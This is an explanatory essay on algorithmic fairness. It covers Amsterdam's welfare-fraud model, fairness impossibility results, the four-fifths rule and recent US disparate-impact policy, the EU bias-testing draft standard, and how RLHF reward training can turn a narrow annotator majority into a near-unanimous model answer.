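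In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to discontinue the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. The city removed some variables in response, including age, and continued the experiment. None of the four measures could capture this more basic objection, because a model can score zero disparity on any of them and still put every applicant under suspicion.

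### Reweighting and the pilot

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do before replacing them, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

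The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. In an invented data set, 40 of 100 past applicants with a Western nationality merited investigation, as did 60 of 100 with a non-Western nationality. The team would give each of the 40 Western applicants who merited investigation a weight of 1.25 and each of the other 60 a weight of 0.83, so that the two sets count equally in training. Non-Western applicants would get a weight of 0.83 if they merited investigation and 1.25 if they didn't. In the weighted data, half of each group merits investigation, so characteristics that are only associated with nationality don't help the model predict who merits investigation.

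This kind of reweighting makes the base rates equal in the weighted data, and equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the impossibility results. But the city's actual applicants still had unequal base rates, so the results still applied to decisions about them.

On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But in the city's 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

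The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method in a final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports relied on results that the city computed, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier numbers. So the evidence on efficiency is mixed, but neither account gave officials grounds to say the model didn't discriminate.

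The model probably led to excess investigations because its scores ran too high for ordinary applicants. It had learned from data in which more than half of the cases merited investigation, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Raising the cutoff might have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since 1,600 applications leave few wrongful flags in each group to compare.

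In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, although staff had wanted another year of testing. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that this was also a decision, one that avoided the question of bias in the manual process. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

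### The whack-a-mole claim

After the reweighting, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. Lighthouse Reports calls it "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing bias on one measure increases it on another when the base rates differ.

The impossibility results prove that the gaps can't all be zero, but several gaps can still shrink together. Many accounts of the results wrongly claim otherwise. A simple change to the Amsterdam figures shows how the gaps can shrink together. Suppose the city had dropped a quarter of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random.

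| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, a quarter of flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 39.8% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 32.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% | 55.6% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Four of the gaps shrink and the gap in false discovery rates stays the same. However, the city would miss 88 more applications that merited investigation for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The city could hardly run a lottery for one nationality, but the arithmetic still disproves the guarantee.

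Better predictions would also have helped, and the Amsterdam model had plenty of room to improve. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a bound by Zhao and Gordon for models that flag the same share of two groups. In such models, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If 47% of one group and 60% of the other merit investigation, the error rates must total at least 13 percentage points. The Amsterdam model, which didn't even flag equal shares, was wrong about 40% of Dutch and 42% of non-Dutch applicants, a total of 82 points. Most of its mistakes came from weak prediction and were not required by any fairness theorem.

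### Settling for nearly equal rates

Few officials need rates to be exactly equal. Calculations in *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) suggest that many combinations of rates become possible if officials accept a small difference between groups, such as five percentage points, in precision and in both error rates. This holds even when base rates differ by 10 or sometimes 20 points.

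The Amsterdam base rates allow such a combination. If precision were 62% for Dutch and 67% for non-Dutch applicants, and the false negative rates were 60% and 65%, the identity would give false positive rates of about 22% and 26%. All three gaps would be at most five points, but the model would find only 35% of the non-Dutch applications that merited investigation, down from 59%.

Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that even approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Their theorem is consistent with Bell and colleagues' finding that conflicting fairness formulas can be satisfied together within a tolerance of five points. The theorem concerns what happens as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, and doesn't specify how much base rates can differ at five points.

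They then looked for fair selections in five real data sets, covering exam results, loans, diabetes and American census data. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, they used an optimization program to search for a selection of a set number of people that made all three rates nearly equal across groups. They required at least 30% of the choices to be wrong, to rule out perfect prediction. The program succeeded for at least one selection size in 29 of 32 cases. Base rates near 50% made success more likely. The program found no fair selection for a German exam on which the base rates of rural and urban students differed by 18 points, at 27% and 9%. It found many for predictions of long travel times, where the racial gap was 21 points but the base rates ran from 49% to 69%.

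The program knew everyone's true outcome when it chose. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that fair selections usually exist, but left open how to train a model to find one without knowing the outcomes. They also show that dividing people more finely, for example by race and sex together, never narrows the largest gap between base rates and may widen it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, had similarly warned the city that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women.

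Bell and colleagues want designers to set the tolerance in advance, together with the people affected and subject experts. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for tutoring offers but too large for jail decisions. In a group of 10,000 people who would have come to court, it amounts to 500 needless detentions.

### Weighing the consequences directly

Nearly equal rates may not be worth having, even if they are feasible. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018, expanded in 2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that designers should compare the results of different policies instead of trying to satisfy formulas. They say the spirit of their criticism also applies to approximate equality.

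Their main example is screening for diabetes. A blood test has a cost c, in money and inconvenience, for everyone who takes it. Early treatment has a benefit b, but only for people who have the disease. For a person whose risk is r, the test is worth taking if r × b is greater than c, which means r must be greater than c/b. If b is 50 times c, doctors should screen everyone with a risk above 2%.

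Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply a diabetes risk cutoff of 1.5%, taken from medical research, to survey data on about 15,000 American adults. At that cutoff, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans would be screened, because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11% against 9%). The false positive rates also differ, at 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. This would leave members of both groups worse off, because some Asian patients would miss a test that was worth taking and some white patients would take one that wasn't.

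The mismatch arises because a false positive rate depends on everyone above the cutoff, including people far above it, while the right place for the cutoff depends only on people near it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that does the most good violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) reports a similar result for definitions of fairness that limit the effect of race on a decision. In its stylized example of college admissions, each policy that obeyed one of these definitions was worse than some alternative on both diversity and the number of graduates.

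Corbett-Davies and colleagues also criticize the practice of leaving race or sex out of a model. Asian patients have more diabetes than white patients of the same age and weight, so a model that ignores race underestimates their risk. A risk cutoff of 1.5% then works like a cutoff of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time and men with the same score about 65%, so the score overstated women's risk. Amsterdam's designers also left out gender and nationality, and found bias by both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the legal, political and social benefits of leaving out race or sex can outweigh the drawbacks.

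The diabetes case is easy because the patient who takes the test is also the person who benefits. A welfare investigation burdens the applicant and benefits the public, but one can still write the decision the same way. If a justified investigation does an amount of good g and a wrongful one does an amount of harm w, the city should investigate when the risk is above w/(w + g). If Amsterdam's scores had been accurate probabilities, its cutoff of 0.56 would have meant that a wrongful investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a justified one was good. An official who thought it was five times as bad would have set the cutoff at 0.83.

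The Participation Council would surely have chosen a higher cutoff than the fraud investigators. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that people disagree about such tradeoffs. They think designers should face them openly, and their results are strong evidence that equalizing error rates is a poor substitute for doing so. The results don't show that disparities are harmless. If one group bears most of the wrongful investigations, the city may have good reason to count that as a separate harm and weigh the size of the gap alongside the other consequences.

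### Keeping measures that disagree

Dai and Xiao take nearly the opposite view and think designers should keep several formulas because they conflict. Their moral reason is that each measure expresses what some group of people means by fairness. A designer who drops the false positive rate, for example, also disregards the people who care about being wrongly flagged. They also argue that a concept like fairness has no single defining feature, so a collection of imperfect measures preserves more of its meaning than any one of them.

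Amsterdam's experience partly supports them. The city told the reporters that its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children, and the outside analysis found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged. With a wider set of measures, the city would at least have seen that the correction for nationality was widening the gap for parents.

Their practical argument is weaker. They expect that training a model on conflicting measures will make it more reliable on new cases, because it can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of one measure. Part of their evidence comes from image analysis, where a method for reconciling conflicting aims made a model better at both labeling objects and judging distances. Those two aims don't exclude each other the way equal precision and equal error rates do when base rates differ, so the result may not carry over to fairness measures.

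Dai and Xiao also can't avoid the final choice. The reweighted model in Amsterdam had a better false positive share but a worse false discovery rate, so someone had to decide whether to use it. They suggest setting acceptable ranges for each measure and recording the moral view behind it, which would make the decision easier to question afterward.

### Changing the decision itself

Green argues that the conflict looks like a limit on justice only because designers study one decision in isolation. He imagines a perfectly accurate risk score, which has no errors and so satisfies every measure in the COMPAS dispute. With the Broward County base rates, it would still label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants high risk, and a court that jailed everyone with that label would jail Black defendants at a higher rate. Green attributes the difference in base rates to past and present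 discrimination, so in his view the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions others imposed on them.

He proposes a two-part remedy as part of his wider method for deciding when to use algorithms at all. Policymakers can address the causes of the unequal base rates, which would make the formulas easier to satisfy together. They can also reduce the harm that follows from an unfavorable decision. In college admissions, that would mean spending more evenly on schools and making a good life less dependent on a degree.

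As a hypothetical example of what the second part could do in Amsterdam, suppose a wrongful investigation takes an applicant 20 hours of paperwork and interviews. With the original model, 1,000 non-Dutch applicants would lose 3,540 hours and 1,000 Dutch applicants 2,740, a difference of 800. If the city replaced the investigation with a half-hour phone call to correct mistakes, the difference would fall to 20 hours. The fairness measures in the table would all stay the same, because they count flags, not what happens after a flag.

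This shows that the impossibility results limit what a tool can do with unequal groups, but not what a government can do about the inequality. The results still apply while the government works on it, and equalizing schools takes a generation. The institution that runs the tool may also lack the power to make the larger changes. After the Smart Check reports appeared, an Amsterdam spokesperson told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the city had long tried to trust applicants and not to punish honest mistakes, but that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish."

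## What a formula leaves out, and whether procedures can supply it

Selbst and colleagues doubt that a formula can state what fairness is, which people assume whether they pick one fairness formula or keep several that conflict. In describing the formalism trap, they argue that fairness and discrimination are procedural, contextual and open to political dispute, and that each of these properties is part of the concept. A designer who leaves them out has replaced the concept with a simpler one, even if the formula works as intended. American law on job discrimination is a good test of this argument because researchers took one of their best-known fairness formulas from it.

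### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally take the difference as evidence that the hiring process works against that group.

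Suppose a warehouse firm hires everyone who passes a written test. It hires 100 of 200 applicants from group A (50%) and 35 of 100 from group B (35%). The ratio of the two rates is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70, which is below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

In court, that number would only open the case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows claims of disparate impact, in which an employer can be liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one group even if nobody intended it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes how such a claim proceeds:

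1. The applicant has to show that a particular practice, here the test, causes the difference.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

If warehouse workers have to read safety labels and the test measures reading, the firm probably gets past the second step. The applicant could reply that a ten-minute exercise with real labels picks equally good workers and would raise group B's selection rate to 45%. If the firm refused to switch, it could lose. A firm with the same 0.70 ratio that tested general knowledge no warehouse worker needs should lose at the second step.

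Duke Power was in that position in the 1971 Supreme Court case that established this kind of claim. It required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination.

### Keeping the ratio and dropping the rest

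The researchers who turned the four-fifths rule into a measure of bias named the measure "disparate impact", after the whole legal doctrine. Selbst and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the measure, later wrote that it is incorrect to equate disparate impact with the 80% threshold alone. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule isn't a legal test for discrimination, and that it flags some practices that need no scrutiny while missing others that do.

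The size of the applicant pool is one reason. A shop that hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails with a ratio of 0.75, although hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. A company that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, although chance could hardly explain a gap of 900 hires.

Raghavan and Kim see further problems when developers use such a test as an optimization objective, because it then affects people's behavior and gives them a reason to game it. The warehouse firm could reach 0.80 in at least three ways.

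| | Group A hired | Group B hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present test | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Use a better test | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Hire fewer people from group A | 87 of 200 (43.5%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.80 |
| Put off 13 people in group B who would have failed | 100 of 200 (50%) | 35 of 87 (40.2%) | 0.80 |

The better test gets five more people from group B into work. Hiring 13 fewer people from group A helps nobody in group B. Advertising where fewer people from group B will see the job can improve the ratio without changing who gets hired. All three satisfy a constraint that requires a ratio of at least 0.80.

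An employer that adjusts its results by race to reach 0.80 may break the law it was trying to obey. In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

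### Procedure, context and dispute

Selbst and colleagues use the example of a firing to explain what they mean by "procedural". An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires her because the shop is closing does not, even though she loses her job either way. Formulas that compare outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. Definitions that limit the effect of race on a decision come closer, since they address the reason for the decision, but they don't specify who has to prove what, or with what evidence.

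The burden of proof can decide a case. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that workers had to prove that an employer's business justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that in 1991 and made employers prove the justification. The warehouse firm's ratio would have been 0.70 under either rule, but if the evidence on both sides had been weak, the firm would have won in 1990 and lost in 1992.

Context matters because people constantly draw distinctions, and only some of them are wrong. Selbst and colleagues cite the philosopher and legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that by "discrimination" people mean wrongful discrimination, and that only the cultural setting shows when a distinction is wrongful. A ratio of 0.70 between applicants with surnames from A to M and those from N to Z would be odd, but people have no history of being excluded because of their surname's first letter. Someone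 who knows the society has to choose which groups the formula compares.

The law also varies with context. The Office of Legal Counsel objects strongly to how the EEOC applies disparate impact to race and sex, but its opinion leaves out age discrimination because that raises different constitutional problems. The same ratio can therefore lead to different inquiries depending on whether it compares Black and white applicants or older and younger ones.

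The third property, openness to dispute, follows from how democracies work. Legislatures, courts and campaigners all change what counts as discrimination. Selbst and colleagues argue that communities should be able to define such norms together, and that locking one into code without a transparent process picks a side in a way that violates democratic ideals.

### Closure by redefinition

A dispute can also end without anyone resolving it. Selbst and colleagues borrow an account of this from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how technologies settle into a standard form. At first, different groups want a new technology to solve different problems, and designers build rival versions. The contest closes when the relevant groups consider their problem solved. Sometimes they do so after restating the problem to fit a solution they already have or can easily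 make, which Pinch and Bijker call closure by redefinition.

Suppose applicants from group B complain that the warehouse test keeps them out of jobs they could do well. The firm asks a software vendor to remove the bias. The vendor turns the request into a constraint, a ratio of at least 0.80, and meets it by hiring fewer people from group A. The firm reports that its hiring is now fair. Nobody has asked whether the test is relevant to warehouse work, and the applicants who complained still have not been hired.

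According to Selbst and colleagues, once designers agree among themselves that mathematics can define fairness, they may assume that any system with a fairness formula is fair. The choice of formula may depend on who has access to the researchers, and the researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" for groups that already have a voice.

Restating a problem can help solve it. Health officials turned "safe water" into limits on particular contaminants, and where suppliers kept to those limits, far fewer people fell ill. But everyone could check the limits against a separate measure, the number of people who fell ill. The warehouse could check its test separately too, for instance by hiring some rejected applicants for a trial period to see whether they can do the job. Without such a check, a team can't tell whether meeting its restated goal has solved the original problem.

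### American policy since April 2025

Developers who wrote the four-fifths rule into a hiring tool before 2025 have seen the policy behind it change. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact claims lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money.

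The largest change came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its Title VII guidelines were unconstitutional. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* presents the opinion as a step in implementing the executive order. The office mainly argues that employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race to even out their numbers, and that the government may not push them to do so. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It also says that courts should presume that tests and background checks are job-related, and that an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.

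Selbst and colleagues would presumably reject most of this opinion, but they agree with it that unequal selection rates don't by themselves establish discrimination. They disagree with it about what an employer should have to explain once the rates differ, and no change to the ratio would settle that.

The lawyers de Kervor and Levine see the policy as an attempt to reverse progress won by the civil rights movement. They also report a second opinion, issued on June 12, which concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorize disparate impact claims in lending. Other agencies have followed:

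- The government's personnel agency, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related.
- The Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July.
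- The Federal Trade Commission gave up cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- The EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.

Hsu (2026) reported on December 8, 2026, in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had voted 2–1 to stop collecting demographic data from employers. The commission had used the data for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, it will have more trouble noticing disparities.

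The law has changed less than the policy. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that courts don't have to follow the June opinion and owe it no deference. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. The Uniform Guidelines are federal regulations, so they stay in effect until the agencies complete a formal process to change them. The EEOC has submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw its disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

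Paperwork can outlast a policy just as code can. On June 24, fifteen days after the opinion, federal officials renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements without change until June 30, 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). Employers must therefore keep records for rules that the Justice Department considers unconstitutional.

"Code calcifies," Selbst and colleagues wrote, and the warehouse firm's tool is an example. In 2024, a ratio of 0.70 would have been a reason to commission a study of whether test scores predict good work. Under the Justice Department's reading, the firm now needs only a plausible reason for using the test, but a judge who rejects that reading may still ask for the study. A tool that enforces a ratio of 0.80 behaves the same way in all three situations. If the vendor had deleted the constraint in June 2026, it would have written the government's new position into the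 code instead, which a court might reject. Someone at the firm should know that there is a choice between the two versions, whichever one it runs.

### A formula inside a procedure

Defenders of formalization can answer that law also relies on sharp numerical rules. A fixed voting age is well known, easy to apply and hard to bend, even though people don't suddenly become wise enough to vote at eighteen. The four-fifths rule has similar advantages. A small employer can work out a ratio in an afternoon, while the full procedure under the guidelines has, by the Office of Legal Counsel's count, between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for each kind of validation study. One critic the Office cites calls them incomprehensible to the typical employer. A ratio that is easy to calculate and helps people see where to look can be worth having for that reason alone.

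Code is also easier to change than law. A developer can replace 0.80 with another value in a minute, while the Uniform Guidelines have been in force since 1978. This is a fair objection to the worry that rules written into code become hard to change. The bigger problem is that nobody may be responsible for noticing when a constraint should change.

Formal methods can help even with the steps that the ratio leaves out. In the third step, an applicant has to find an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. A computer can compare thousands of models and pick out those that might qualify. Suppose the warehouse firm replaces its test with a model that predicts who will do the job well, and a search finds two alternatives to that model.

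| | Correct predictions | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 80% | 0.70 |
| Alternative 1 | 80% | 0.83 |
| Alternative 2 | 78% | 0.95 |

Alternative 1 is just as accurate and has less disparate impact, so the firm would struggle to justify refusing it. An applicant without access to the firm's data could not have found it. The Office of Legal Counsel would not count alternative 2 as equally effective, because it makes more mistakes. Someone else might think that two points of accuracy matter little in a warehouse but a great deal in an operating theater. The search can identify the tradeoff, but a court or legislature has to decide how much accuracy a firm should give up.

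So the defenders are right that a formula can work inside a procedure. The people running the procedure would have to give reasons for the formula, let people appeal, set dates for reviewing it, and publish any revisions.

### What the draft European standard would fix

The European Union is building a procedure of this kind. Its AI Act states what companies must achieve, and technical standards describe how they can do it. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes prEN 18283, a draft standard on testing AI systems for bias, which opened for public comment in October 2026.

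The draft doesn't prescribe one formula, and it acknowledges that companies can't optimize every bias metric at once. Instead it tells the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to take these steps:

- Identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
- Fix the tolerable error before testing.
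- Record all of this in a "bias profile" that becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a company from testing first, finding a gap of seven percentage points, and then deciding that eight is acceptable. The written justification also preserves some of what the ratio alone leaves out, because someone has to give a reason for the metric.

The provider still makes the choice. In Napolitano's example, 100 candidates with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes apply for a job, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. A tool could recommend 30 from each group, for a selection-rate ratio of 1.0, but at least 10 of the red candidates recommended would be unqualified. Or it could recommend 80% of the qualified people in each group, 40 blue and 16 red, for a ratio of 0.40. A provider could apparently describe either approach in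 a bias profile, as long as it gave a justification.

Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output but only recommended for real-world outcomes. A company could therefore comply without finding out what employers do with its system's recommendations, even if they depart from them as New York's judges departed from their tool's advice. Most systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, including those for hiring and credit, also need only an assessment by their developers before use, not an outside audit.

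Napolitano's strongest objection is that the bias profile goes to the authorities, while the applicants being scored have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose, why it chose it, or how much error it accepts. It is also hard for outsiders to follow how the standards are written. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request to the European Commission to make that process more open.

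The Commission uses a less numerical method for EU-funded AI researchers, who rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). They don't assign numeric scores or average across rights, so excellent privacy protection can't cancel out serious discrimination. But a four-level scale is still a formalization, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a harm is at the second level or the third.

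### What an appeal can reach

The remedy people most often propose for a bad score is an appeal, but how much an appeal helps depends on what it can change. Suppose a hiring tool gives an applicant 58 points and the cutoff is 60. She might have any of several complaints.

| Complaint | What would have to change | Can her own appeal change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The record leaves out two years of my experience | The data | Yes |
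| I took time off to care for my father, so make an exception | One decision | Yes, if the reviewer may overrule the tool |
| A cutoff of 60 turns away too many good people | The cutoff | Usually not |
| Unbroken employment isn't a sign of merit | The objective | Usually not |

An appeal that corrects the data helps the person who wins it but doesn't change the rule. If the tool rejects 400 people a year because of career gaps, 5% of them appeal, and half of those win, only ten people get another chance. The next year, the tool rejects another 400. The tool might look better than before because the firm can point to its appeals process.

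Some people have no decision to appeal. Napolitano describes a Global Witness investigation into how Facebook delivers job advertisements. In France, women made up 93% of the people shown advertisements for preschool teachers but only 6% of those shown advertisements for mechanics, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. A woman who never saw the mechanic's job couldn't know that she had missed it. The equality bodies of the Netherlands and France both found the delivery system discriminatory. It took this outside investigation to make Meta, which owns Facebook, defend the system's objective. The company rejected the French decision and said that its algorithms simply aim to reach the people most interested in what is on offer.

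A disparate impact claim also allows a broader challenge than an individual appeal. The worker challenges the practice, not just her own result, and in the third step she can propose an alternative practice. The June 2026 opinion would make this much harder by requiring her to prove that her alternative is just as effective, taking its cost into account. She would lose if that were reasonably debatable. Few alternatives to a hiring objective are beyond debate, so on this reading the employer's choice of objective would nearly always stand.

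The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) offers some evidence on how people feel about an ordinary right of appeal. It describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in decisions on welfare benefits. Participants could choose a human administrator with a longer wait, such as eight weeks, or a faster decision by AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, and half the participants in one British survey received Universal Credit.

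Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An official who asked the general public about the tradeoff would therefore get an answer that the people affected don't share.

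The researchers told some of the British participants that they could appeal the AI's decision to a human administrator. This raised trust only slightly and barely changed people's basic view of the system. Many British participants said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were equally fast and accurate.

Appeals may still be useful despite this result. The appeal was hypothetical and the surveys measured trust, whereas a real appeal may restore someone's rent money whether or not she trusts the system. Participants were asked to accept more wrongful rejections in return for speed, but they could appeal only individual decisions, not that trade-off. The surveys didn't test whether people would trust a system more if they could help change its objective.

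To let people challenge the objective itself, an institution would need more than a complaints form. It would have to publish the objective and the reason for it, so that people could see what they were disputing. It would also have to accept complaints from groups as well as individuals, and name someone with the authority to change the formula. Finally, it would have to set a review date and specify which events would bring the review forward. For the warehouse firm, those events might be a new court ruling on disparate impact, or ten successful appeals for the same reason within a year. After each review, the firm would publish what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing.

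Even then, the people who object may lack the power to decide, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did over the city's welfare model.

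## Building a training reward from helpfulness and harmlessness

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company derives the reward from people's judgments of its chatbot's answers. A critic therefore has no number to dispute, unlike a rejected warehouse applicant, who can challenge the 0.80 in a hiring tool. When the people judging the answers disagree, the training calculations determine how much of that disagreement is preserved.

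### From guidelines to a reward

The company first writes guidelines that tell annotators what to look for. Some leave nearly all interpretation to the annotators. For HH-RLHF, a 2022 data set of responses compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) quotes that line as an example of a hands-off approach to ethical questions. The data set is still widely used. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and over 500 public reward models trained on it.

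Each annotator then reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Annotators don't record why they chose it or how strongly they prefer it, so someone who slightly prefers answer A counts the same as someone who finds answer B appalling.

The third step turns these choices into scores. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which links the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the share of people who prefer A:

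share preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives an answer a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to each annotator's choice, averaged over all the choices. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

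Finally, the company trains the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty for leaving the starting model:

maximize: expected reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every answer the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities shift. Engineers add the penalty because a reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it learned from. The weight β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

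*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the optimization methods back to control theory, where an engineer can define success, for example as using the least energy. Applying these methods to conversation requires the further assumptions that people have preferences about the answers, that a number can measure those preferences, and that a higher number means better behavior. The paper also found that companies rarely released their reward models or tested them rigorously, although values enter the system through these models.

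### How 60% becomes 98%

A woman has a job offer abroad, but her elderly father wants her to stay. She asks a chatbot whether to take the job. Answer A advises her to go and answer B advises her to stay. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer A.

The loss is lowest when the formula's predicted share for A equals the observed 60%, so the reward model records the split accurately. The minimum is at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A gap of two points would imply that 88% prefer A, and would raise the average loss from 0.67 to 0.93.

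The split disappears in the next step. At the optimum, the trained model's odds of giving A instead of B are:

starting odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model advises her to go about 98% of the time. It does so because the penalty is small compared with what the model gains by always giving the higher-scoring answer, which can be checked by setting B's score at zero.

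| Share of the time the model gives A | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.002 | 0.241 |
| 98.3% | 0.399 | 0.061 | 0.338 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0.069 | 0.336 |

With β at 1, the model would give A exactly 60% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 69%. Engineers usually choose β to keep training stable, but it also determines how often the model gives the minority's answer. The starting model matters too. If the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that share to 87%. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the shift may be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

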